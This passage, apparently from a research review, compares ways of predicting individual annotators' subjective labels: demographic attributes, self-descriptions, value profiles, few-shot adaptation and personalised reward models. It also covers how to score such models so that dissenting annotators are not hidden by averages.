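For known annotators and new conflicts, macro-F1 was 56.0 with no comments from the annotator. It was 58.6 with up to five demographic comments, 57.4 with attitudes, 56.1 with experiences and 56.0 with relationships. The best method used the five comments most similar to the conflict, regardless of category, and raised macro-F1 to 62.6.

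But about three quarters of those similar comments contained none of the four kinds of personal information. Many of the example comments that Henderson and colleagues print begin with an abbreviated verdict on another conflict. The five most similar comments may therefore give the model the person's verdicts on similar cases, which would make them more like example labels than a self-description.

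In an appendix, Henderson and colleagues tested new annotators. The kind of information the model received made little difference, as accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.6% for every kind, including ten further categories that they found by clustering the comments. Accuracy was almost the same for known annotators when the conflicts also appeared in training, so the model seems to have relied on other people's verdicts on the same conflicts. The test had no version without the annotator's comments, so it can't show whether self-disclosures helped at all.

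### How to make a value profile

A value profile is a short written list of the values that might explain how somebody labels. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, make and test one as follows:

1. Divide each annotator's labels at random into two parts.
2. Show the first part to a language model and ask for a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the person may have. The instructions allow speculation but ask for general beliefs that would apply in other situations.
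3. Train a second model on half of the annotators to predict the other part of their labels from the item and the profile.
4. Test this second model on the remaining annotators, using profiles made from their own labels in the same way.

If Ema gave high ratings to several personal insults and low ratings to swearing among friends, her profile might include "dislikes personal attacks" and "tolerates casual profanity". The second model was not trained on data from Ema, but it may have learned from other people's data how those phrases relate to ratings.

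All the test annotators are new, but most of the test items in the opinion and safety data also appear in training with other people's labels.

### Profiles compared with attributes and labels

Sorensen and colleagues repeated the test with attributes instead of the profile, and with some of the annotator's own labels. The table shows the percentage of new annotators' remaining labels that the model predicted correctly on the four largest datasets. The last column uses up to 16 labels for safety and up to 32 for the others.

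| Data | Item only | All attributes | Value profile | One own label | Up to 16 or 32 own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | 52.0 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 53.9 | 62.3 |
| Toxicity | 70.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 76.3 |
| Safety (DICES-990) | 71.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 | 72.9 | 77.0 |
| Moral judgements | 59.2 | – | 77.3 | 68.1 | 77.9 |

On toxicity and safety, the value profile improved predictions for new annotators by about 4 points, while attributes made almost no difference. Attributes did well only on the opinion survey, mainly because they included politics. Political ideology alone gave 59.2%, while gender, race and education each gave between 52.1% and 52.5%. Ideology is itself an attitude, and it closely overlaps with what a survey of political opinions measures.

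Fleisig and colleagues found that attributes and survey answers helped predict judgements in the same toxicity data, but probably mostly for known annotators. Sorensen and colleagues gave their model 18 such facts about new annotators, including whether they considered toxic comments a problem, and accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The opinion on toxic comments alone also added 0.2 points, while one label from the new annotator added 1.1. But the training half of their data covered only about 430 people, so these facts might help somewhat more with a larger dataset.

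They also tried self-descriptions on a smaller dataset, in which people chose between chatbot responses. Accuracy was 56.6% with the responses alone and 58.9% with the person's self-description added. A model given only the person's age did equally well, and the margins of error were between 1 and 2 points, so this is weak evidence for self-descriptions.

The moral judgements come from an unusual dataset in which each "annotator" is a value, right or duty, not a person, and the correct description of each one is known. Given that description, the model was right 80.1% of the time, more often than when it was given 32 labels. A short description can therefore work very well for a new annotator if it accurately states what determines the labels, but nobody has such an exact description of Ema.

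### Much of the difference is strictness

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted annotators into groups, each with one shared profile. A new annotator joins the group whose profile best predicts the labels they have already given. On the safety data, using two groups gave 75.6% accuracy, almost the same as using a separate profile for each person. One group's profile begins with a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's begins with a strong reaction to hostility.

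Much of what the profiles captured on this dataset may therefore be how strict each person is in general. When the researchers used four groups, each had a similar mix of ages, genders, races, education levels and countries. Strict and lenient people were spread across all these attributes, which helps explain why the attributes failed on the same data.

General strictness was less useful for toxicity, where two groups did no better than the comment alone. Eight groups reached 73.1%, below the 74.8% for individual profiles. The profiles of the eight groups mention more specific reactions, such as tolerance of profanity or discomfort with stereotypes.

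### A profile compresses labels

A value profile looks like an alternative to collecting labels, but it has to come from labels first. Write *S* for the labels that Ema has given and *V* for the profile made from them. The model that writes *V* knows nothing else about her, so *V* can't add information to *S*:

$$P(y \mid x, S, V) = P(y \mid x, S)$$

An ideal model would therefore predict Ema at least as well from her labels as from her profile. A real model might do better with the profile if the profile describes a pattern that the model would miss in the raw labels. On the four large datasets, though, predictions from the labels were always better.

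To measure how much the profile loses, Sorensen and colleagues compare average losses. The loss on one label is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the label the person chose. The information in a description is the amount by which it lowers the average loss. On toxicity, the loss was 0.569 without information about the annotator, 0.509 with the profile and 0.489 with up to 32 labels, so the profile kept about

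$$\frac{0.569 - 0.509}{0.569 - 0.489} = 75\%$$

of the information. Without rounding, the figure is 76%. It was 71% for safety, 74% for the opinion survey and 94% for the moral judgements.

These percentages may overstate how well the profiles do. Sorensen and colleagues say that both methods used the same labels, but their technical notes say the profile writer read all the labels in the first part, which could be hundreds per person in the safety data. The model that used labels directly read at most 16. The results also depend on which model writes the profiles. Those in the table come from Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the safety data, predictions were slightly worse with profiles written by two smaller models than with no profile.

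A profile's main advantage is that people can read it. Sorensen and colleagues showed Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities for the same item, and asked it to match each profile to its predictions. It was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions therefore mostly follow the ordinary meaning of the profile.

People can also correct a profile because they can read it. Several values could explain the same few labels, and the instructions encourage speculation, so Ema's profile may include beliefs she doesn't hold. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or write them from the start. An edited profile could contain information that isn't in Ema's labels, so the limit above would no longer apply. Sorensen and colleagues didn't test whether such edits improve predictions.

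## How many labels does a model need from a new annotator?

A developer can adjust a model to a new annotator using a few of that person's labels, instead of turning the labels into a value profile. This is called adaptation. A model can learn how strict Ema is in general from a handful of labels, but it needs more to learn which comments she reacts to. In a 2026 test on preferences between chatbot responses, even 50 comparisons from a new user didn't improve predictions.

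### Estimating how strict someone is

Suppose annotators differ only in being harsher or milder than average. The rating that annotator *j* gives comment *i* is then

$$y_{ij} = m_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the comment's average rating over everybody, *b* is how much harsher the annotator is than average, and *e* is the label noise, meaning whatever else affected this one rating. Across people, *b* averages zero and has variance *t*, while *e* averages zero and has variance *s*. We assume *m* is already known, perhaps because many other people have rated the same comments.

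Ema rates *k* comments. Her mean deviation *d* is the average difference between her ratings and the comments' usual ratings. It equals her true strictness plus the average of *k* noise terms, which has variance *s*/*k*. If *k* is small, *d* may be high only because she happened to dislike one comment, so the model should multiply it by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The expected squared error of *wd* as an estimate of *b* is

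$$E[(wd - b)^2] = (1-w)^2\, t + w^2\, \frac{s}{k}$$

The first term is the cost of ignoring part of her real strictness, and the second is the cost of believing the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight:

$$-2(1-w)\,t + 2w\,\frac{s}{k} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{kt}{kt + s}$$

Statisticians call *wd* a shrinkage estimate because it pulls the person's own average towards everyone else's. With this weight, the remaining error in *b* is *t*(1 − *w*).

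This example uses *t* = 0.25 and *s* = 1, the same spread as in the earlier example with two groups of 52 annotators. The table shows the expected squared error on Ema's next rating, with the shrinkage estimate and with her mean deviation used without shrinkage (*w* = 1).

| Labels from Ema | Weight | Error with shrinkage | Error at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 | – |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
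| 4 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

If Ema's first four ratings average 1.5 points above the usual ratings, the model should assume she is 0.75 points harsher than most people. For a comment that averages 2.4, it would predict 3.15. Without this shrinkage, the model predicts much less accurately with one label than with none, and it needs four labels to do as well as it would with none.

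Four labels give half of the possible improvement, and 12 give three quarters. The halfway point is always at *k* = *s*/*t*, so reaching it takes more labels when people are more alike. If *t* were 0.05, Ema would have to label 20 comments to get halfway.

The same formula shows how many labels a set of attributes is worth. Attributes that explain a share *r* of the differences in strictness reduce the error in *b* from *t* to *t*(1 − *r*). Labels do the same when *w* = *r*, which happens at

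$$k = \frac{r}{1-r} \cdot \frac{s}{t}$$

With *s*/*t* = 4, attributes that explain 5% of the differences are worth about a fifth of one label. They would have to explain 20% to be worth a full label. This fits Sorensen and colleagues' finding on toxicity that one label from a new annotator helped more than 18 facts about the person did.

Their results also suggest that a ratio of 4 is about right. On toxicity, the first label brought 19% of the improvement from up to 32 labels, and on safety, 21% of the improvement from up to 16. With that ratio, the formula gives 23% and 25%. The match is only rough, because they measured the share of correct predictions instead of squared error.

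### What strictness leaves out

People also differ in which comments they react to. Suppose Ema rates personal insults a point higher than most people and swearing a point lower. If she labels equal numbers of both, her mean deviation is close to zero, and the formula treats her as an average annotator however many labels she gives. Sap and colleagues found this kind of pattern among conservatives.

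A model could estimate a separate deviation for each kind of comment, but it would have to divide Ema's labels among the kinds. If *t* and *s* stay the same, dividing 12 labels among three kinds gives four labels each, and the weight drops from 0.75 to 0.5. With 12 kinds, each gets one label and the weight drops to 0.2. A model can do better if it has learned from other annotators which reactions are correlated. If people who object to insults usually object to mockery too, Ema's ratings of insults are also evidence about how she would rate mockery.

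The simple formula treats these reactions as noise. Ema might give the same insult a 5 every time she sees it, yet the formula would assign most of that 5 to *e*. A model that learns her particular reactions can therefore get its error below *s*, so *s* is not a lower limit on the error.

### Testing adaptation on five datasets

Lo and colleagues designed PERSEVAL to test models on people who are not in the main training data. They divide people into annotators, who supply the training labels, and users, who supply the test labels, and vary three conditions. The model may or may not receive attributes. It may get none of the users' labels, a few during training, or a few after training. The test texts may be new, or they may appear in training with other people's labels.

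They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, and gave it the user's ID and attributes as special tokens. This model can adapt only during training. The scores are F1 for the "yes" label (hateful, offensive or ironic), except for safety, where they are macro-F1.

| Data | Test texts | Text only | Attributes | Attributes and a few labels | ID and a few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (DICES-350) | new | 34.0 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 43.4 |
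| | seen | 44.0 | 45.3 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| Irony | new | 55.5 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 53.4 |
| | seen | 57.9 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Brexit tweets | new | 56.7 | 55.8 | 54.4 | 51.2 |
| | seen | 59.2 | 58.7 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | new | 68.8 | 69.1 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| | seen | 69.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| Offensive tweets | new | 66.5 | – | – | 66.5 |
| | seen | 66.7 | – | – | 68.1 |

Adaptation clearly helps only on safety ratings of new conversations, where a few labels and an ID raise macro-F1 by more than 9 points, and attributes alone raise it by 6. On irony and hate speech, no version differs from the text-only model by more than about 2 points. On the Brexit tweets, adaptation makes the predictions worse.

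The safety gain is large but uncertain. As in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment, the data include the 19 people whose poor work may make them unusually easy to predict. The text-only model is also weak on new conversations. Its macro-F1 there is 34.0, not far above the 25 that a model would get by always answering "safe", and any extra input that makes it choose the rarer labels more often could raise that score. Lo and colleagues didn't test for this by shuffling the attributes, and they report one score for each version without a margin of error.

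Other people's labels on the same conversations helped about as much as information about the user. With these labels, the text-only model scored 44.0, slightly more than the best adapted model scored without them. Adding information about the user to these labels gained less than 2 points. When every user counted equally, the text-only model was slightly ahead (44.8, compared with 43.9 to 44.6 for the others).

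These results can't show how many labels a model needs, because Lo and colleagues don't give the number of labels they used to adapt RoBERTa. They do give that number for two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral, which they prompted without any training. For each test text, a search program picked the five most relevant texts that the same user had labelled, and the prompt included them with the user's labels.

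| Data | Model | Text only | Attributes | Five labels | Five labels and attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Llama | 29.0 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 36.5 |
| | Mixtral | 23.2 | 25.6 | 30.6 | 30.3 |
| Irony | Llama | 52.9 | 48.4 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| | Mixtral | 48.7 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| Brexit tweets | Llama | 50.2 | 52.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 |
| | Mixtral | 25.5 | 34.4 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama | 59.3 | 51.5 | 62.6 | 63.7 |
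| | Mixtral | 64.8 | 64.4 | 63.2 | 63.4 |
| Offensive tweets | Llama | 55.6 | – | 61.3 | – |
| | Mixtral | 53.8 | – | 53.1 | – |

Five labels helped in seven of the ten cases. They improved Llama's predictions on hate speech by 3 points but worsened its predictions on the Brexit tweets by 17. Lo and colleagues suspect that the Brexit data are unusual because the annotators are so polarised. But Mixtral gained 19 points from five labels on the same tweets, so polarisation can't be the whole explanation.

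Labelled examples also teach a chat model what the task is and how often people in this dataset answer "yes". Five examples from a different person would do that too. The experiment didn't compare the user's examples with another person's, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from learning about the user.

### Sixteen labels or 128?

Golazizian, Ziabari and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation*, varied the number of labels. Their method has two stages:

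1. A few annotators label all the training texts, and a model with a separate head for each of them learns from their labels.
2. Each new annotator labels *k* texts, and a copy of this model trains further on those labels. They tried 16, 32, 64 and 128.

They used the Brexit tweets and a new collection of 2,000 Reddit posts, which 24 American undergraduates had each labelled as about morality or not. For comparison, they trained separate heads for all annotators together, using either all the labels or a share of each person's labels within the same budget. For the results in the table, three of the six Brexit annotators and six of the 24 students labelled everything. The scores are F1, averaged over all annotators, including those from the first stage.

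| Data | Model | Heads, same budget | Heads, all labels | 16 random labels | 128 random labels | 128 balanced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit | RoBERTa-base | 41.7 | 43.1 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 47.1 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 36.6 | 47.5 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 51.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 33.5 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 33.9 | 38.4 |
| Morality | RoBERTa-base | 76.3 | 77.6 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 78.1 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 77.9 |
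| | Llama 3 8B | 66.9 | 71.3 | 67.9 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

The RoBERTa models did nearly as well with 16 random labels from each new annotator as with 128. The difference was about 2 points on the Brexit tweets and less than half a point on morality. On the hate-speech posts from Gab, the scores were 45.5 with 16 labels and 46.3 with 128. The number of labels a Gab annotator had given was also not significantly related to how well the model predicted that annotator's judgements. Llama 3 improved more between 16 and 128 labels but started lower.

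Golazizian and colleagues didn't test the first-stage model on new annotators with no labels, so even the first 16 labels may have added little. The first stage certainly accounts for much of the final model's performance. When they skipped it and trained an ordinary language model on 16 random labels from each person, F1 was about 23 points lower on the Brexit tweets and 12 points lower on morality.

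The morality scores are also less impressive than they look. About 64% of the labels are "moral", and a rule that always answers "moral" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.64. If F1 counts only that label, as the low scores on the Brexit tweets suggest, the rule scores

$$\frac{2 \times 0.637}{1 + 0.637} \approx 0.78$$

for a typical annotator. The best models in the table score 79.8 and Llama 3 never reaches 78, so none of them can have learned much about what these students find moral. The Brexit tweets are a better test, but they have only six annotators.

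The "balanced" column shows the best results on the Brexit tweets, but a developer couldn't easily reproduce them. A balanced sample contains equal numbers of texts that the new annotator finds hateful and not hateful, so choosing it requires already knowing the annotator's labels. Since only about 13% of the labels are "hateful", a new annotator would have to label about 500 random tweets to supply 64 hateful ones, and about 60 to supply the 8 needed for a balanced sample of 16.

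This still suggests that the rare labels are the valuable ones. In 16 random tweets, a typical annotator finds only two hateful, and two examples are little evidence of what that person considers hateful. Golazizian and colleagues tried two ways to choose better texts without knowing the new annotator's labels. One picked texts the first-stage annotators had disagreed on, and the other balanced the sample by their majority vote. With 128 labels, the disputed texts did about a point better than random ones on the Brexit tweets with both RoBERTa models. On morality they did slightly worse, or nearly 5 points worse with Llama 3. Balancing by majority vote was usually no better than random choice.

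The reported budgets leave out the new annotators' labels. For morality, the 25% budget covers only the six students who labelled everything. Adding 128 labels from each of the other 18 raises it to about 30%, which is still far less than having everyone label everything. With 16 labels each, the increase is negligible.

### Learning preferences from comparisons

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer instead of asking for a rating. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response a score, and training then pushes the chatbot towards responses that score highly. A personalised reward model gives each user *u* their own scores, *r*<sub>u</sub>. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends on the difference:

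$$P_u(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_u(A) - r_u(B)\big)$$

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and a difference of zero gives 50%.

If Ema scores every response one point lower than the average annotator, the point cancels out when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. A model can learn her strictness from a handful of ratings, but strictness has no effect on comparisons. To predict Ema's choices better than it could from everyone else's, the model has to learn what she likes, such as short answers or cautious ones. Each comparison also provides little information because it has only two possible outcomes.

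Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a user's tastes in three steps:

1. A language model converts the responses that the user has compared into vectors.
2. An encoder reads these vectors and the user's choices, and outputs a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, *z*, that stands for the user's tastes.
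3. The reward model scores new responses from their vectors and a value of *z* drawn from this distribution.

The encoder and the reward model learn together by maximising

$$E_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choice} \mid A, B, z)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{comparisons})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first part rewards good predictions of the user's other choices. The second penalizes moving the distribution *q* away from a fixed starting distribution *p*, which represents a user the model has no information about. This penalty works much like shrinkage, because a user's comparisons have to improve the predictions enough to outweigh it. The model needs no further training for a new user, since the encoder can process their comparisons immediately.

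Poddar and colleagues tested this on simulated users. One test had two users, one who always preferred the more helpful response and one who always preferred the more honest one. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted 49.8% of their choices, and the personalised model predicted 74.8%. With four types of user, the scores were 53.5% and 61.5%.

The first of these tests is far easier than adapting to a real person. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which both simulated users agreed, so a single comparison is enough to tell which user is choosing. They also used the same types of user in training and testing. A real new user may not resemble anyone in the training data and may choose inconsistently. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the answers that the encoder read, the personalised model still did better than the ordinary one.

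In simulated robot tasks, they also used the model to select the comparisons that would give the most information about *z*. It then needed only half as many comparisons to reach the same performance. Selecting examples this way may be more useful for comparisons than for rare labels, because a developer can write two responses that differ in exactly the respect in question.

### A few basic tastes, mixed differently

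Another approach assumes that everyone's taste is a mixture of a few basic ones. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, train *B* basic reward functions, *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>B</sub>, on everybody's comparisons and give each user a weight for each:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{u,k}\, R_k(x, y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is the response. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, the basic functions stay fixed and the model learns only the *B* weights, so it should need few comparisons.

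They tested the method on simulated users and on two datasets from real people. One contains workers' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The other, PRISM, contains the chatbot preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries. The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each model predicted correctly. The shared reward model learns from everyone's comparisons and gives a response the same score for every user.

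| New users | Comparisons from each | Shared reward | Poddar and colleagues' method | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated, very different tastes | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| 20 Reddit workers | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| 643 PRISM users | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The PRISM result, an apparent 10-point improvement in predictions for a new user from only four comparisons, is probably unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, got lower accuracies when they ran LoRe themselves. They report that LoRe's creators told them a bug in the released data-preparation code had affected the published numbers.

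Poddar and colleagues' method did worse than the shared reward on both sets of real people in the table, though it had done well on their own simulated users. The same bug may have affected these comparisons.

### Fifty comparisons and no gain

Eldagla and colleagues built a version of LoRe that separates what people have in common from what is particular to each of them. Every user's weights are a shared part plus a personal part:

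$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

The weights can be negative, so one user can like what another dislikes. Setting δ to zero turns the model into a shared reward, which makes it easy to measure how much the personal part adds.

They tested this on 200 people from Community Alignment, a collection of chatbot preferences from five countries. Half of them had given more than 225 comparisons. The new model predicted about 67% of known users' held-out choices, compared with 64% for the reward model they started from and 61% for LoRe. But removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The improvement came from the shared part, even for people with 250 comparisons or more.

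To test new users, they trained the model on 140 people, froze the shared part, and learned only the personal part, δ, for each of the other 60 from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. Adapting to the new user never did better than using the shared reward alone. It was 1.2 points worse with five comparisons, and the difference disappeared with more, partly because a penalty on large values kept δ close to zero.

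Under the shrinkage formula, a few labels can't make predictions worse on average, because labels get less weight when there are fewer of them. The loss at five comparisons therefore suggests that the model gave those labels too much weight. Better shrinkage would remove the loss but wouldn't produce a gain.

Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether the method can find personal tastes, using data where they knew such tastes existed. They invented 60 users who often wanted opposite things. A single shared reward predicted 52% of these users' choices, and a personal one predicted 91%. They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences between people with as little data as PRISM has for each user, which is about 15 held-out comparisons and a similar amount for training.

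It might still miss weaker tastes, or tastes that the underlying reward model doesn't represent in a simple way. All the personal rewards are weighted sums of features from one frozen model with 8 billion parameters. If that model has no feature for dry humour, no choice of weights can represent a user who likes it. The test was also small, with sixty new users. But it used real people and the right baseline, so the result seriously challenges the idea that a few comparisons are enough.

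### More hopeful results from 2026

Other recent work reports that adaptation does succeed. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also use a weighted sum of basic rewards, but they train the model specifically to adapt. For each known user, training starts from a shared set of weights *w*<sub>0</sub> and adjusts them slightly on some of the person's comparisons:

$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_u(w_0)$$

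Here *L*<sub>u</sub> is the error on those comparisons and α is the size of the step. Training then measures the error of *w*<sub>u</sub> on the person's other comparisons, and changes *w*<sub>0</sub> and the basic rewards to reduce it, giving more weight to users whom the model predicts badly. After many rounds, *w*<sub>0</sub> should be a point from which a few small steps lead to good weights for almost anyone. Small steps also keep a new user's weights close to the shared ones, which has a similar effect to shrinkage. Cai and colleagues report that this method consistently beats those they compared it with.

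Another way to get by with few comparisons is to add unlabelled data. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly turns unlabelled responses into extra training examples for each user. Its method had the highest average accuracy of the eight tested, for known and new users, on four datasets, two of which contain real people's choices. The extra examples come from the model's own guesses, so they can't contain new facts about the user, but they may help the model make better use of the few real comparisons.

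A written summary of the comparisons seems to be less reliable. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a method that turns a user's comparisons into a written persona and prompts a language model to judge responses as that person would. For users of Amazon, Yelp and Google, the judge picked from 64 candidate texts and was scored on how closely the wording of its pick matched the user's real text. Its picks improved on random ones by only 1% to 2% of the amount that perfect picks would have, and a judge without the persona did no worse. Matching someone's wording is a different task from predicting their labels, where value profiles did help. Even so, a description that sounds like a particular person may barely help a model choose what that person would want.

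## Which annotators are predicted worst, and how should success be measured?

Most of the scores so far are averages over many people, and a model can score well on average while predicting particular annotators badly. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* that algorithms for predicting individuals do worst on people who often disagree with everyone else. This is awkward for perspectivism, because individual models are meant to represent these people, whose judgements a majority vote discards.

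### Dissenters are the hardest to predict

The study tests 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They include models with a separate head for each annotator, methods from recommender systems, a 2026 model for filling gaps in tables, and simple averages. Lowmanstone and colleagues left out chat models, which cost too much and did no better in early trials. They hid 5% of the labels in each dataset and had every algorithm predict them.

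They gave each annotator a disagreement score. For each text, they took the share of the other annotators who gave a different label, then averaged these shares over all the texts the person had labelled. On the comment about voting, Ema's share is 1 because nobody else chose a 5, and Ana's is 0.5 because two of the other four people differ from her. An annotator's sparsity is the share of the dataset's texts that the person did not label. A regression then related both to the prediction error:

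$$Y_{mda} = \alpha_{md} + \beta_D D_{da} + \beta_S S_{da} + \gamma C_{da} + \varepsilon_{mda}$$

*Y* is the mean squared error of algorithm *m* on annotator *a* in dataset *d*, divided by the square of the rating scale's range. *D* is disagreement and *S* is sparsity, both measured in standard deviations. *C* accounts for how many of the annotator's labels are in the test set. Each pair of dataset and algorithm has its own constant α, so the regression compares annotators who labelled the same dataset.

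| | Change in error per standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

A scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4, so 0.025 corresponds to 0.025 × 16 = 0.4 squared points. If a model's typical error is 1 point for an average annotator, it is √1.4, or about 1.2 points, for an annotator whose dissent is one standard deviation above average.

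Part of this link is almost automatic, because one of the 15 algorithms predicts each text's average rating for everybody, so its errors have to be larger for people far from the average. That algorithm beat all the others on some datasets. But Lowmanstone and colleagues repeated the regression six times, leaving out a different family of algorithms each time, and the link remained when they left out the simple averages. More elaborate models probably share the problem because their predictions also stay close to the average when they have little evidence about a person.

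Some of the extra error may also come from careless annotators, whom the study doesn't separate from people with unusual opinions.

### Does it matter how much someone has labelled?

The result for sparsity surprised Lowmanstone and colleagues, who had expected people with fewer labels to be harder to predict. They suggest that someone who withholds ratings for privacy may still be predicted almost as accurately. However, every annotator in the study had at least one label in the training data, so the study can't show whether having some labels is better than having none. Sorensen and colleagues found that labels from a new person like Ema do help.

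The study is also correlational, as Lowmanstone and colleagues point out, since they didn't experimentally remove anyone's labels. People who label a lot may differ in other ways, for example by working faster and less carefully, which could cancel out the benefit of the extra data. The method also gives little weight to people with the fewest labels, because anyone with a single label is only in the training set and the regression gives more weight to people with more test labels. Sarumi and colleagues' trials on smaller samples came closer to an experiment, and they found that the number of labels per annotator did matter.

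Lowmanstone and colleagues also advise dataset creators who want accurate models to work on guidelines that increase agreement among annotators. Such guidelines might well raise the scores, but partly by removing the differences of opinion that individual models are meant to predict.

### An average can hide the people a model fails

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each label 300 test comments as offensive or not, Dev labels 60 and Ema labels 40. Two models predict their labels with these accuracies:

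| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Carla | 90% each | 86% each |
| Dev | 50% | 75% |
| Ema | 40% | 75% |
| All 1,000 labels | 85.6% | 84.9% |
| Average per annotator | 72.0% | 81.6% |
| Worst-served annotator | 40% | 75% |

If all labels count equally, model A looks slightly better, even though it gets more than half of Ema's labels wrong, because her 40 labels are only 4% of the total. If each person counts equally, model B is almost 10 points ahead. The choice of average had the same effect in real data when Mokhberian and colleagues compared separate heads with a majority-label model.

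Averaging per annotator only corrects for differences in how much people label. If 95 annotators share the common view and five don't, those five still make up only 5% of the average. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) therefore also reports the average F1 of the 10% of annotators who are predicted worst. The paper justifies this with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that an arrangement should be judged by how it treats the people who are worst off.

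The worst-served group can, however, look bad by chance. Suppose a model is 75% accurate for everyone, and each annotator has ten test labels. Measured accuracy for the lowest 10% of annotators will average only about 50%. Using the lowest 10% instead of the single lowest person reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It is safer to choose the group before looking at the predictions. A researcher could, for example, calculate disagreement scores from the training labels, as Lowmanstone and colleagues did, and report the accuracy for the most dissenting tenth.

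### The right distribution with the wrong people

Many studies don't score individuals at all. They compare the predicted label distribution with the real one. A traditional measure is cross-entropy, where *p* is the real share of each label and *q* is the predicted share:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

Cross-entropy scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how divided people are as well as on how good the model is. A perfect prediction scores 0.95 for the comment about voting, where 60% of ratings are a 1 and 20% each are a 4 and a 5, but 0 for a comment that everyone rates 1. Cross-entropy also ignores the order of the scale. If a model predicts 60% for a 1, 40% for a 4 and nothing for a 5 on the voting comment, its cross-entropy is infinite, because it gave no probability to a rating that somebody chose.

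The Wasserstein distance, which does take the order into account, is only 0.2 for the same prediction. But even this measure ignores who gave which rating:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ema | Wasserstein distance | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | – |
| Model C | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

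Model C predicts the distribution of judgements perfectly but gets only Carla's judgement right. A moderator using it would know exactly how divided people are but would be wrong about everyone who is offended. Model D captures none of the disagreement but predicts three of the five people's judgements correctly.

If a model predicts each person's rating accurately, it also predicts the distribution of those people's ratings accurately, though the converse doesn't hold. When the individual predictions are combined into a distribution, its Wasserstein distance from the real one is never larger than the average individual error. This is because correcting each person's rating is one way to turn the predicted distribution into the real one, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change that would do so.

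A model can also score well on contested texts without distinguishing them from texts that people agree on. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated parts, points out that predicting about 50% for everything scores well on contested texts, because the real votes on them are also close to 50%. The study therefore also tests whether the model ranks contested texts above those that people agree on, which a model that predicts 50% everywhere fails to do.

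Xu and Jurgens describe newer measures that check whether a model preserves the pattern of who agrees with whom. Model C would fail this check because it predicts that Dev and Ema agree and that Ana and Ben disagree. These measures complement individual scores but can't replace them, since a model could preserve the pattern while getting every rating wrong, for example by giving Ana, Ben and Carla a 5 and giving Dev and Ema lower ratings that differ from each other.

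### Two rankings from one competition

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition scored both kinds of prediction on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 15 teams on four datasets. In one, 872 people rated replies for sarcasm on a scale of 1 to 6. In another, 506 people judged whether replies in nine languages were ironic. The other two concerned paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, with only four annotators each.

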